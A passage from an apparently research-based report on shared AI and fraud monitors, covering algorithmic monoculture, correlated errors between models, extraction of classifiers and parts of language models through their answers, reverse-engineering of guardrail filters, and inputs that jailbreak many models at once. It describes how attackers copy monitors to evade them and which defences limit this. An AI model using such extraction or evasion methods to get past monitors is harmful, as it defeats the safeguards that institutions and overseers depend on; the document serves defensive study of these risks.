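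Repairing a monitor also differs from patching software. A patch usually closes a particular hole, but an operator who retrains a monitor on one successful attack may leave similar inputs unflagged. If the operator instead lowers the monitor's threshold for flagging, every institution that uses it may block more honest customers.

### Harm from sharing without an attacker

A shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if nobody tries to exploit it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) consider two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own recruiters or an algorithm available to both. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the remaining candidate it ranks highest. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's recruiters, but it gives both firms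 the same ranking, whereas the two sets of recruiters make independent mistakes.

For a small invented case, let three candidates be worth 9, 3 and 0 to any employer. Recruiters rank them correctly half the time and otherwise put them in random order. The algorithm ranks them correctly 56 percent of the time and otherwise also puts them in random order. The average value of the person a firm hires is then:

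| | Other firm uses recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses recruiters | 5.19 | 5.09 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 5.41 | 5.12 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each gets 5.12, less than the 5.19 each would get if both used recruiters. If the algorithm ranks the best candidate last, neither firm hires that person, which happens about 15 percent of the time. With separate recruiters, the second firm evaluates the remaining candidates independently, and both firms miss the best one only about 8 percent of the time.

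Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the recruiters are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though they would be better off if neither did. The proof needs two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. The firm that hires second must also be better off when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. A sufficiently accurate algorithm is still better for everyone. In the example, the harm disappears once the algorithm ranks the candidates correctly about 59 percent of the time.

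In this result, firms select from a limited pool of candidates who do nothing to influence their rankings. The harm arises because the second firm must choose from whoever the first one leaves. Institutions that share a monitor don't compete in this way. When one bank blocks a payment, for example, it doesn't change which payments another bank receives. The theorem therefore can't show how much a shared monitor helps an attacker, but it does show that an institution can't judge whether sharing is good for everyone by testing the monitor's accuracy on its own cases.

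### Gaming one target or many

Job applicants can also try to influence an algorithm, which makes the hiring model more like evasion. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) calls this gaming when it raises someone's score without making them a better candidate. The paper compares monoculture with polyculture, in which different firms use different algorithms.

The argument against monoculture here is that everyone aims at a single target. It draws on *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018), which models how people divide their effort between gaming and real improvement according to what the evaluator rewards. Gaming one test raises the score on that test a lot, while real improvement raises the score on every test by less.

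Suppose that, for the same effort, an applicant can either game one algorithm and add 10 points to their score on it, or learn a useful skill and add 3 points to their score on every algorithm. If all firms use the same algorithm, gaming is better. If ten firms each use a different one, learning the skill adds 3 points at every firm, but Hedden and Raghavan point out that the applicant may still do better by gaming one firm's algorithm, since most people need only one job.

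They suggest that all firms could instead use an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines the others, for example by averaging their scores. Gaming one of the ten algorithms then raises the average by only 1 point, while gaining the skill raises it by 3. The ensemble is still a monoculture, but it rewards real improvement. They conclude that gaming gives no compelling reason to prefer polyculture.

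The ensemble deters applicants partly because they have an honest alternative. A fraudster cannot make a stolen card genuine, so they must evade the ensemble, attack something else or give up. The ensemble may still deter fraudsters by making evasion harder. If risk scores run from 0 to 99 and the ensemble averages ten of them, an attacker who changes only one model's score can lower the average by at most 9.9 points. But if the models have correlated errors, one change to the input may lower several scores at once.

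An ensemble that everyone uses is also a shared monitor, with its own boundary that an attacker can learn. Suppose the ensemble in the illustration raises the cost of learning tenfold, to $500,000. The attacker would still gain $800,000 from forty institutions that repair separately, for a profit of $300,000. The cost of learning would have to rise more than sixteenfold to make the attack unprofitable.

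### Attackers who need only one success

Hedden and Raghavan deny that monoculture leaves more people unemployed, because jobs are limited and the same number gets filled either way. They accept, however, that if every firm hired anyone who scored above a fixed threshold, a given applicant would be more likely to find a job under polyculture. Monitors usually work this way too. A bank, for example, approves every payment that passes its checks rather than a fixed number of payments.

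Suppose each of forty unrelated monitors has an independent 5 percent chance of missing a particular fraudulent input. An attacker who tries it at all forty institutions gets through at least once with probability

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87 percent

If forty institutions share one monitor with a 5 percent miss rate, an input has a 5 percent chance of getting through, but if it passes at one institution, it passes at all of them. On average, the input gets through at two institutions whether they share a monitor or use different ones with the same miss rate. Compared with using diverse monitors, sharing makes a breach of at least one institution less likely but a breach of all forty more likely.

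The calculation assumes that the attacker tries a fixed input and learns nothing from the answers. Trying a refused input elsewhere is pointless when the monitor is shared, so a persistent attacker has to change the input. If the attacker eventually finds a version that passes, the 5 percent miss rate no longer describes the risk.

Whether a shared monitor is safer than many different ones depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who wants one dangerous answer from any AI provider benefits from having many different safeguards to try, because getting past the weakest may be enough. A payment fraudster who needs hundreds of successes to recover the cost of learning to evade a monitor benefits when it is shared. An attacker who wants the records of one particular hospital gains nothing from other hospitals being vulnerable, so sharing helps them mainly if another copy of the monitor is easier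 or safer to practise on.

### The case for sharing

The comparisons so far have assumed that shared and separate monitors are equally good. In practice a shared monitor may be better, because its developer can learn from every user's cases and spend more on building it. A small bank may see too few frauds of a given type to train a monitor on them, while forty banks together may see enough.

Hedden and Raghavan tested the value of pooling in simulations of hiring. They gave each of 1,000 candidates a true value and gave each firm an estimate of that value with random error. They compared three arrangements: all firms share one estimate, each uses its own, or all use the average of the separate estimates. Over 1,000 runs, the average produced the best hires, separate estimates did almost as well, and a single shared estimate did worst. Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel.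 With ten firms, it reduces the typical error from 0.5 to about 0.16.

A vendor that offers every client the same model gets this benefit only if the model draws on information the clients would otherwise have used separately. The simulations also assume independent errors, which real models trained on similar data are unlikely to have. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that ensembles are always practical, because someone has to pay to collect all the data and build all the models.

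Sharing can also narrow what a monitor learns. In another of their simulations, people repeatedly chose whichever of two options had done better so far. When everyone saw the same results, an unlucky start could put everyone off the better option, and nobody tried it often enough to correct the mistake. Separate groups were more likely to gather enough evidence to identify the better option. Similarly, if a shared fraud monitor blocks an unusual but honest type of payment at every bank, no bank may find out that those payments were honest. The vendor could let a few through to check, but some of them would be fraudulent.

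The clearest advantage of sharing against an attacker is that the institutions can repair all their monitors together. In the illustration, a better model would make the attack unprofitable only if learning became more than sixteen times as expensive. Repairing all forty monitors after 10 successes in total also makes the attack unprofitable, without raising the cost of learning. The repair could come as late as the 25th success, because the attacker makes no profit until the 26th.

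Common repair requires someone to notice the pattern. With twenty-five successes spread across forty institutions, each victim may regard its loss as an isolated case. The vendor of a hosted service is well placed to notice the pattern because it can combine clients' reports with its pooled query records. If each institution runs its own copy, the vendor may not hear about the attack, and a corrected version protects only the institutions that install it. For example, the owners who left Slammer's patch uninstalled for six months had the disadvantages of a monoculture but didn't benefit from the common repair.

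## Experiments on copying a classifier through its answers

To extract a model, an attacker chooses inputs, records the model's answers, and fits a substitute that answers the same way. Some methods fit the substitute by ordinary training, with the recorded answers in place of correct labels. Others solve for the model's parameters using what the attacker knows about its form. According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), methods differ in how they trade off number of queries, computing time and closeness of the copy.

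Solving is easy when a simple model returns confidence scores. Suppose the invented payment monitor with two features returns the probability that a payment is fraudulent, which it calculates from

log-odds = 0.6 × (amount in hundreds of dollars) + 0.9 × (attempts) − 7.5

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). The monitor blocks a payment if they are 0 or more, which gives the same decision boundary as before. An attacker tries three payments:

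| Payment | Probability returned | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| $900, third attempt | 0.6457 | 0.6 |
| $700, third attempt | 0.3543 | −0.6 |
| $900, second attempt | 0.4256 | −0.3 |

Cutting the amount by $200 lowers the log-odds by 1.2, so each hundred dollars adds 0.6. One fewer attempt lowers them by 0.9. The attacker can then work out the constant, −7.5, and so copy the whole monitor with three queries. From verdicts alone, the attacker would have learned only which side of the boundary each payment was on. The monitor is a logistic regression, and copying one with d features takes d + 1 queries.

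Working on a copy can also save queries. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) describe a model that recognised the faces of 40 people. An existing attack could reconstruct those faces, but would have needed about 800,000 queries to the model. Copying the model took 41,216 queries, and the faces reconstructed from the copy looked the same as those reconstructed from the original.

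### Accuracy and fidelity

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a copy's accuracy, how often it gives the correct answer, from its fidelity, how often it gives the same answer as the original. A company that distils a rival's language model through many accounts mainly wants accuracy and has no use for the rival's mistakes. An attacker who wants to evade a monitor needs fidelity, because the monitor's mistakes include letting some harmful inputs through.

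Suppose a monitor and its copy each classify 95 percent of inputs correctly but never misclassify the same input. They agree on 90 percent of inputs, yet the original flags every harmful input that gets past the copy.

Jagielski and colleagues found that how often a copy agrees with the original classifier on ordinary inputs can be a poor guide to how often it agrees on attacks. They trained copies of a clothing-image classifier on its answers. The copies agreed with the original on 93.4 percent of ordinary test images, but on only 67.1 percent of images altered to fool it. Giving the copies the original's starting weights and order of training data raised these figures only to 93.7 and 73.6 percent, because tiny variations in the hardware's calculations still made the models diverge.

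A poor copy may still be enough to evade the original classifier. Tramèr and colleagues describe work from the same period in which copies agreed with the original on only about 80 percent of inputs, but attacks designed on them were still likely to work against it. An attacker can also try several candidates on the original and keep whichever passes, and a closer copy reduces the number of failed tries.

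### Copying models on commercial services

Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own accounts on two hosting services, Amazon and BigML, and then copied them through ordinary queries. Amazon's models were logistic regressions. Copying one took between 278 and 1,485 queries and at most two and a half minutes, and cost 3 to 15 cents. BigML's were decision trees, which sort each input through a series of questions to an end point with its own label and score. Copying two of the trees took 1,150 and 4,013 queries. All the copies matched the originals on every input tested. For the logistic regressions, the number of queries depended on the number of features and categories, so training on more data gave no protection.

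With trees, scores helped the attacker tell end points apart. In some trees, every end point had its own combination of label and score, so an answer showed which one an input had reached. In others, many end points shared a combination, which could hide parts of the tree from the attacker. BigML also accepted inputs with some features missing, which let the attacker explore a tree from the top down. This option was tested locally on a public spam-detection tree with 219 end points but only 78 different combinations. It cut the number of queries from 42,324 to 21,808 and raised the copy's agreement with the original on test emails from 87.2 to 99.7 percent.

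Tramèr and colleagues then tested what an attacker could do without scores. They ran these tests on their own computers, and the query counts are averages over several datasets:

| Model | Queries with scores | Queries with labels only | Agreement with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two categories | 41 | 827 | over 99% |
| Logistic regression, more categories | 260 | 26,000 | over 99.9% |
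| Small neural network | 5,410 | 108,200 | 98–99% |

When the attacker could see the scores, the copies of the logistic regressions were perfect and those of the neural networks were over 99.9 percent faithful. Hiding the scores meant that copying took 20 to 100 times as many queries, and it made the copies of the neural networks somewhat less exact. But at Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, even 108,200 queries would have cost about $11.

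Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, studied evasion by an attacker who sees only whether the system accepts an input. The attacker knew the number, type and range of the features, but not the kind of model or its training data. Sethi and Kantardzic report that evasion was easy on ten real-world datasets and against Google's prediction service. Their attacker could use any input that the classifier wrongly accepted, however different from the original, whereas a spammer with a particular product to sell has less freedom.

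They also examined blocklists, which stop an attacker from sending the same successful input again. Blocklists were ineffective against an attacker who had copied the classifier, because the attacker could use the copy to produce many different inputs that passed.

A network's answers can also reveal its design. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (ICLR 2018) reports inferring properties of a hidden network, such as its architecture and training procedure, from a sequence of queries. This information made attacks on the network more effective. For a shared monitor, it could help an attacker choose the right public model to practise on, which may take less effort than copying the monitor.

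### Deeper networks

Jagielski and colleagues also solved for the weights of neural networks with one hidden layer. Copying a network with 12,500 parameters took about 150,000 queries, and copying one with 100,000 took about 1.2 million. The copies agreed with the originals on at least 99.98 percent of test images. With a refined version of the method, every attack designed on a copy also worked on the original. However, the method needed the network's raw outputs at 64-bit precision, which few services provide.

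Later researchers have struggled to extend such methods to deeper networks. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Navigating the Deep* that earlier attempts seldom got past the third hidden layer. The team extracted networks with eight hidden layers, but each layer had only eight neurons, and the copies were very precise on just 73 percent of the input space. Their method also relied on full-precision outputs.

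Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, point out that the label-only extraction of a network with 935,370 parameters, published in 2024, depended partly on inside access. To find the sign of each neuron's weights, the 2024 researchers had used a program that could read the network's internal state. Ito and colleagues replaced this step with a calculation that reuses answers the attacker already has. They then made what they believe are the first complete copies of trained deep networks from labels alone.

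Those networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98 percent of 100,000 test inputs. The inputs were random numbers instead of images, so this figure does not measure how often the copies would agree with the originals on attacks. Some differences between a copy and its original may also be unavoidable. Ito and colleagues concluded in 2025 that even an exponential number of queries cannot recover the exact weights of a neuron that never switches off.

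This research still relies on assumptions that favor the attacker. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026), for example, assumes that the attacker knows the network's architecture and can submit any list of numbers as input, and that the network calculates with high precision. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses the need to know the architecture.

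### Parts of language models

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, list several reasons why these methods do not work on commercial language models. Such models take text as input, so an attacker cannot make tiny adjustments to it. They are also far larger, contain components the methods cannot handle, and return less precise outputs.

Carlini and colleagues instead recovered only the last layer. This layer turns h internal numbers into a score for each of tens of thousands of possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), so every full list of scores is a combination of the same h patterns. Once an attacker has collected h different lists, any further list is a combination of those already seen. The attacker can find h, a measure of the model's size, by noting when this starts to happen. The attacker can also work out the layer's weights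 from the lists, except for a change of coordinates that does not affect the scores.

OpenAI's service returned the scores of only the top few tokens. But it also let users raise or lower the score of any token, which made it possible to reconstruct the full lists. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of one small model for $4 and another for $12. They found the size of two versions of GPT-3.5 for $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering the last layer's weights would have cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed the sizes. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to the next one.

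OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what an attacker could still learn from one score per generated token and the response time. On 32 open models, they estimated h with an average error of 23 percent. For models with at least three billion parameters, they estimated the number of layers and the total number of parameters with errors of about 53 percent. Their attack typically required about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at an illustrative price of a dollar per million. To estimate h to within 30 percent, it used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 attack. The restrictions made the attack much more expensive and less exact, but did not stop all leakage.

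*Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) found that outsiders can also approximate the policy of a hosted AI filter from its answers. This is more directly relevant to evasion than a model's size, which reveals little about what a monitor built on that model will flag.

### Defences that limit answers

Returning only labels has the clearest measured benefit. Tramèr and colleagues found that it increased the number of queries needed to copy a model by 20 to 100 times. It also completely stopped the method that Jagielski and colleagues used to solve for weights, although the 2026 label-only results show that this protection has begun to weaken for very small networks. However, it can substantially limit what honest clients can do. For example, a bank that receives only labels cannot set its own threshold or send borderline payments to a human reviewer.

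Rounding keeps the scores more useful but gives less protection. If the invented monitor rounds its three probabilities to 0.65, 0.35 and 0.43, the boundary for a second attempt in the attacker's copy is $946 instead of $950. That difference hardly matters to an attacker who stays a few dollars below the boundary.

Tramèr and colleagues found much the same for logistic regressions with several categories. Rounding scores to four or five decimal places had no effect on extraction. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still worked much better than with labels alone. Rounding protected some decision trees well, because more end points then had the same score and the attacker could not tell them apart.

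Returning only the highest scores may hinder copying even less. Jagielski and colleagues copied an image classifier with 1,000 categories, and compared attackers who saw all the scores with attackers who saw only the top five. In the largest test, seeing only five scores lowered fidelity, measured on the models' top five guesses, from 96.2 to 95.9 percent.

A vendor can also add noise to its scores. Carlini and colleagues expect that enough noise would prevent their attack, but warn that it could make the model less useful. If the vendor draws new noise for every answer, an attacker can repeat a query and average the scores, which reduces the noise about tenfold after 100 repetitions. Noise that never changes the verdict has no effect on attacks that use only labels.

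Delaying answers mainly hinders attackers who need one answer before they can choose the next query. The queries for copying a logistic regression from its scores don't depend on earlier answers, so an attacker can send them all at once and wait. Even searches by repeated halving can run side by side. In the earlier worked example, with three features and eight halvings per feature, running the three searches together would take eight days if each answer came a day late. An email provider could wait a day before closing a spammer's account, but a shop can't wait that long to accept a card.

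Restrictions on language models also hinder legitimate uses. Carlini and colleagues note that developers adjust token scores to keep a model's output in a required format, for example. They suggest letting users adjust scores or see them, but not both in the same query. This would make their attack about ten times as expensive.

Clients can also use scores to detect when a vendor has changed a model without announcing it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that can detect changes as small as a single step of further training. Checking a model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 or more for methods that rely on the text of the answers. In the paper's survey, 23 percent of the model services the researchers could reach through the marketplace OpenRouter returned scores. An institution that uses a shared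 monitor could run such a test to find out when its vendor had altered the model, and an attacker could use it to find out when a copy had gone out of date.

A vendor of a shared monitor also has to apply these limits to every client. If the vendor hides scores from shoppers but shows them to shops, a criminal who can open a shop's account can still collect them. A copy of the monitor built from those scores would be useful against every other shop on the service.

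### Laboratory copies and real attackers

Most of these experiments show what an attacker could recover if nobody interfered. Tramèr and colleagues attacked models in their own accounts, Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's permission, and the researchers studying deep networks attacked models they had trained themselves. None of these results shows how many queries a criminal could make before a vendor closed the account.

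Queries to a payment monitor can also be much more expensive. At Amazon's rate, the 26,000 label-only queries for a logistic regression with several categories would have cost $2.60, whereas a fraudster can lose a stolen card with each query. The fraudster may also be unable to choose the inputs freely. Tramèr and colleagues had to work out how Amazon processed its inputs, but they knew what the inputs were and could set each one. A fraudster may not know which payment details a monitor uses, and can't easily change some of them, such as the past behaviour of the card's real owner.

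Extraction also seems harder than evasion, as Tramèr and colleagues observe, so a lack of known extractions by criminals would not show that a monitor is hard to evade. The researchers who copied Proofpoint's email filter showed that extraction can work against a deployed monitor, but they were testing its security and did not need to make a profit. For a criminal, a copy is worth making only if reducing failed attempts saves more than the queries cost before the vendor next retrains the model.

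## Experiments on whether different models miss the same things

Only experiments can show how well an attack on one monitor works against related but not identical monitors, or against monitors from other vendors. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which showed that versions of a program written by separate teams can fail together. Engineers had hoped that such teams would make different mistakes. Researchers have since run comparable tests on AI models. In most, they count the mistakes that models share on ordinary questions, and in a few, they search for inputs that defeat several models at once.

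### Ordinary mistakes

Two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are usually right, so raw agreement reveals little about shared blind spots. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

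On multiple-choice questions, observed agreement is the probability that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer according to the probabilities it assigns. Chance agreement is how often two models as accurate as these two would agree if their mistakes were unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64 percent of questions and pick the same wrong option on another 1.3 percent, for a total of 65.3 percent. If they agree on 75 percent, CAPA is (75 − 65.3) ÷ (100 − 65.3), or 0.28. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 is the maximum.

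Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 language models on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, but the cause remains unknown.

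Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reached the same conclusion with a simpler measure, how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. On Hugging Face, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On Helm the figures were 60 and 33 percent. Two Helm models from different companies, Google and Writer, agreed on 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

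After allowing for other factors, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. Also on Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average models did. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and again found that more accurate models had more correlated errors.

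These figures do not translate directly to monitors. A monitor has only two verdicts, so two monitors that miss the same harmful input always give the same wrong answer. The measure that Kim and colleagues use covers only cases where both models are wrong, so it does not capture how often that happens, which is what matters to an attacker.

### Shared training data

Models may make the same mistakes because they were trained on the same data. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Picking on the Same Person* by training small models to predict two or three different things about the same people, such as whether someone has a job and whether they have health insurance. In one setup, all the models learned from the same sample of people. In the other, each model learned from its own sample of the same size, drawn from the same population. The researchers divided the share of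 people on whom every model failed by the share expected if failures were independent. If two models each fail on 10 percent of people, the expected share is 1 percent, so an observed share of 2 percent gives a ratio of 2.

Models that shared training data generally had a higher ratio than models trained on separate data, even though their accuracy was almost the same. The effect did not appear in every test, and it faded as the samples grew, because large samples from one population resemble each other anyway.

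Sharing a base model had less consistent effects. Bommasani and colleagues trained image classifiers either from scratch or on top of CLIP, a large model trained on images and captions from the web. The classifiers trained from scratch shared more failures than those built on CLIP, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that CLIP's broad training kept the classifiers built on it from picking up quirks of the small dataset. For both images and text, models that kept the base fixed and trained only a final layer shared more failures than models that retrained all the weights. Two institutions that adapt the same base model lightly may therefore share more blind spots than two that adapt it thoroughly.

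### From correlated errors to joint misses

Correlation alone does not determine how many harmful inputs get past two monitors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study false agreement, which is the share of false claims that two models both accept. If accepting a false claim stands for letting a harmful input through, false agreement is the rate of joint misses:

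FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. With error rates of 10 and 5 percent, independent errors give joint misses of 0.5 percent. With the same error rates, a correlation of 0.3 raises this to about 2.5 percent. The maximum is 5 percent, ten times the rate for independent errors. It occurs when the weaker model misses everything the better one misses, so adding it as a second check catches nothing more.

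Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement for 15 open-weight models from five families on five datasets. Their main tests used a simple linear classifier to label claims as true or false from a model's internal activations, rather than using its written answers. Researchers call such a classifier a probe, but the word here does not mean the test inputs that attackers send. One version, the mass-mean probe, compares the average activations for true and false claims, and the other uses logistic regression.

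| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation with both versions, but it lowered false agreement by only about one point with the first and not at all with the second. When Gorbett and colleagues kept only the three families that had several models each, the formula's correlation term for mass-mean fell from 4.9 to 3.8 points, but the independent term rose slightly, from 4.9 to 5.1, partly offsetting the drop. The small reduction in false agreement disappeared when the paired models were similar in size. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so which two models are paired matters far more than whether they come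 from different families.

The formula also helps interpret the finding that better models make more similar mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested current models as judges that choose the better of two answers. One panel consisted of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, and another of five smaller open-weight models. A mixed panel combined those five with six frontier models, including three versions of Gemini. The paper used RewardBench, a general test of such judges, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns the safety of answers.

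| Panel | Test | Mean accuracy | Error correlation | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight | RewardBench | 66% | 0.20 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | RewardBench | 92% | 0.56 | 93.3% |
| Mixed, eleven models | RewardBench | 78% | 0.19 | 91.5% |
| Five open-weight | PKU-SafeRLHF | 65% | 0.29 | 69.0% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | PKU-SafeRLHF | 71% | 0.60 | 68.0% |
| Mixed, eleven models | PKU-SafeRLHF | 67% | 0.25 | 71.3% |

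On RewardBench, the three frontier judges made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors overlap more than the open-weight judges' errors do, but they make so few that joint errors are still rarer. Putting each panel's averages into the formula gives joint error rates of about 5 percent for a pair of frontier judges and 16 percent for a pair of open-weight ones. This advantage largely disappears on the safety test, where the frontier judges are only slightly more accurate than the open-weight judges and their errors are twice as correlated. That test had only 300 pairs of answers, too few to rank the majority votes reliably.

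Choosing frontier judges from different companies did not make them more independent. On RewardBench, the average correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies, 0.40 between versions of Gemini, and only 0.07 between a frontier judge and an open-weight one. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data, did find a difference by model family, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them.

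Correlation also limits what a larger panel can add. A standard formula converts n judges with average error correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent judges, n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected.

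### Mistakes an attacker searches for

The experiments so far used questions that nobody had designed to fool the models. Studies of attacks usually measure transfer by finding an input that defeats one model and counting how many others it also defeats. But an attacker can look for inputs that defeat many models at once, then use a second or third input for the rest. SAR, the measure that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues proposed in October 2026, is the number of inputs such an attacker needs divided by the number of models in the pool.

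Finding that number is a covering problem. Each input covers the models it defeats, and the task is to cover a chosen share of the pool with as few inputs as possible. Take an invented pool of six monitors and three inputs that all serve the attacker's purpose:

| Input | Monitors it defeats |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 1, 2, 5 |
| C | 3, 4, 6 |

An attacker needs only A to defeat four of the six, so SAR is 1/6, or 0.17. Defeating all six requires only B and C, so SAR is 2/6, or 0.33. A is the input that transfers best, but it doesn't help in the second case, because an attacker who starts with A still needs both B and C.

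Nobody has a complete list of inputs for real models, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for one input that defeats as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat with the rest. In the example, this method would start with A and use three inputs instead of two, so it gives only an upper limit on the true number. For eight models, that limit is at most about three times the true number if each search finds the best input available, which no practical method can guarantee.

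They first tried the measure on classifiers of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, in three pools of 20:

- In the least diverse pool, the models differed only in their random starting weights.
- In the middle pool, they also differed in their samples of training images and in how the training process distorted those images.
- In the most diverse pool, they differed in architecture as well.

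Average accuracy was between 98.0 and 99.2 percent. When the attacker could change each image only slightly, the most diverse pool had a substantially higher SAR than the other two, and its SAR was still the highest when the attacker could make larger changes. The researchers then trained 20 diverse models on labels from a single teacher. Attackers then needed substantially fewer inputs to defeat 85 percent of the pool, but attacks on individual models succeeded about as often as before, so an institution that tested only its own model would not have noticed the change.

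The language-model experiments used 100 harmful requests, and a model counted as defeated if an automatic classifier labeled its reply harmful. One pool had six models (five Qwen and one Llama), and the other had eight models from five developers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues measured each pool before further training, after training on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and again after training on answers from Claude Opus. The table shows the mean number of inputs needed per request.

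| Models to defeat | Before | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the six | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| Half of the six | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| All of the eight | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
| Half of the eight | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Training on a common teacher made both pools easier to defeat with few inputs. Of the two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 accounted for most of this effect in the eight-model pool and Claude Opus for most of it in the six-model pool. Even before the shared training, one or two inputs were usually enough to defeat half of a pool.

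Some of the drop may have occurred because training made each model easier to defeat on its own. The researchers set SAR to its maximum of 1 if the search could not defeat enough models, so such training can lower SAR even if the models' weaknesses overlap no more than before. In a separate pool of ten small models, SAR fell by 15.0 percent after training on DeepSeek-R1's answers, but the models' individual robustness also fell, by 5.3 percent. Adding a pool in which every model learned from a different teacher would separate the two effects better.

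The attackers in these experiments also had advantages that few real attackers have. Most searches relied on full access to every model in the pool, whereas a criminal might have a copy of one bank's monitor and know nothing about another's. The pools were small, and the language models were general assistants that should have refused a request rather than monitors that should have flagged it. In a study closer to monitors, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that neither the weak spots that safeguards share nor their misses on the same inputs predict how well the assembled system resists attack.

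### Average overlap and worst-case overlap

The results from the two lines of research seem to conflict on how much diversity helps. Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing models from different families barely reduced joint misses, while the digit classifiers became much harder to defeat together once their architectures and data varied. The results differ partly because two families of language models may learn from much the same text. The experiments also use different measures, since false agreement is an average over a fixed set of inputs, while SAR depends on the few inputs that defeat the most models.

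Suppose two pools each contain twenty monitors, and every monitor misses 5 percent of harmful inputs. In the first pool, the misses are independent. In the second, all twenty monitors miss the same 1 percent of harmful inputs, and their other misses are independent.

| | Independent misses | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation | 0 | 0.19 |
| Joint misses by two monitors | 0.25% | 1.16% |
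| Inputs that defeat all twenty | practically none | 1% |

The pools differ by less than one percentage point in false agreement, but the difference is far bigger for an attacker. In the second pool, one harmful input in a hundred gets past every monitor, so an attacker who tries a few hundred variations will probably find one that does. In the first pool, the attacker needs several different inputs to get past all the monitors.

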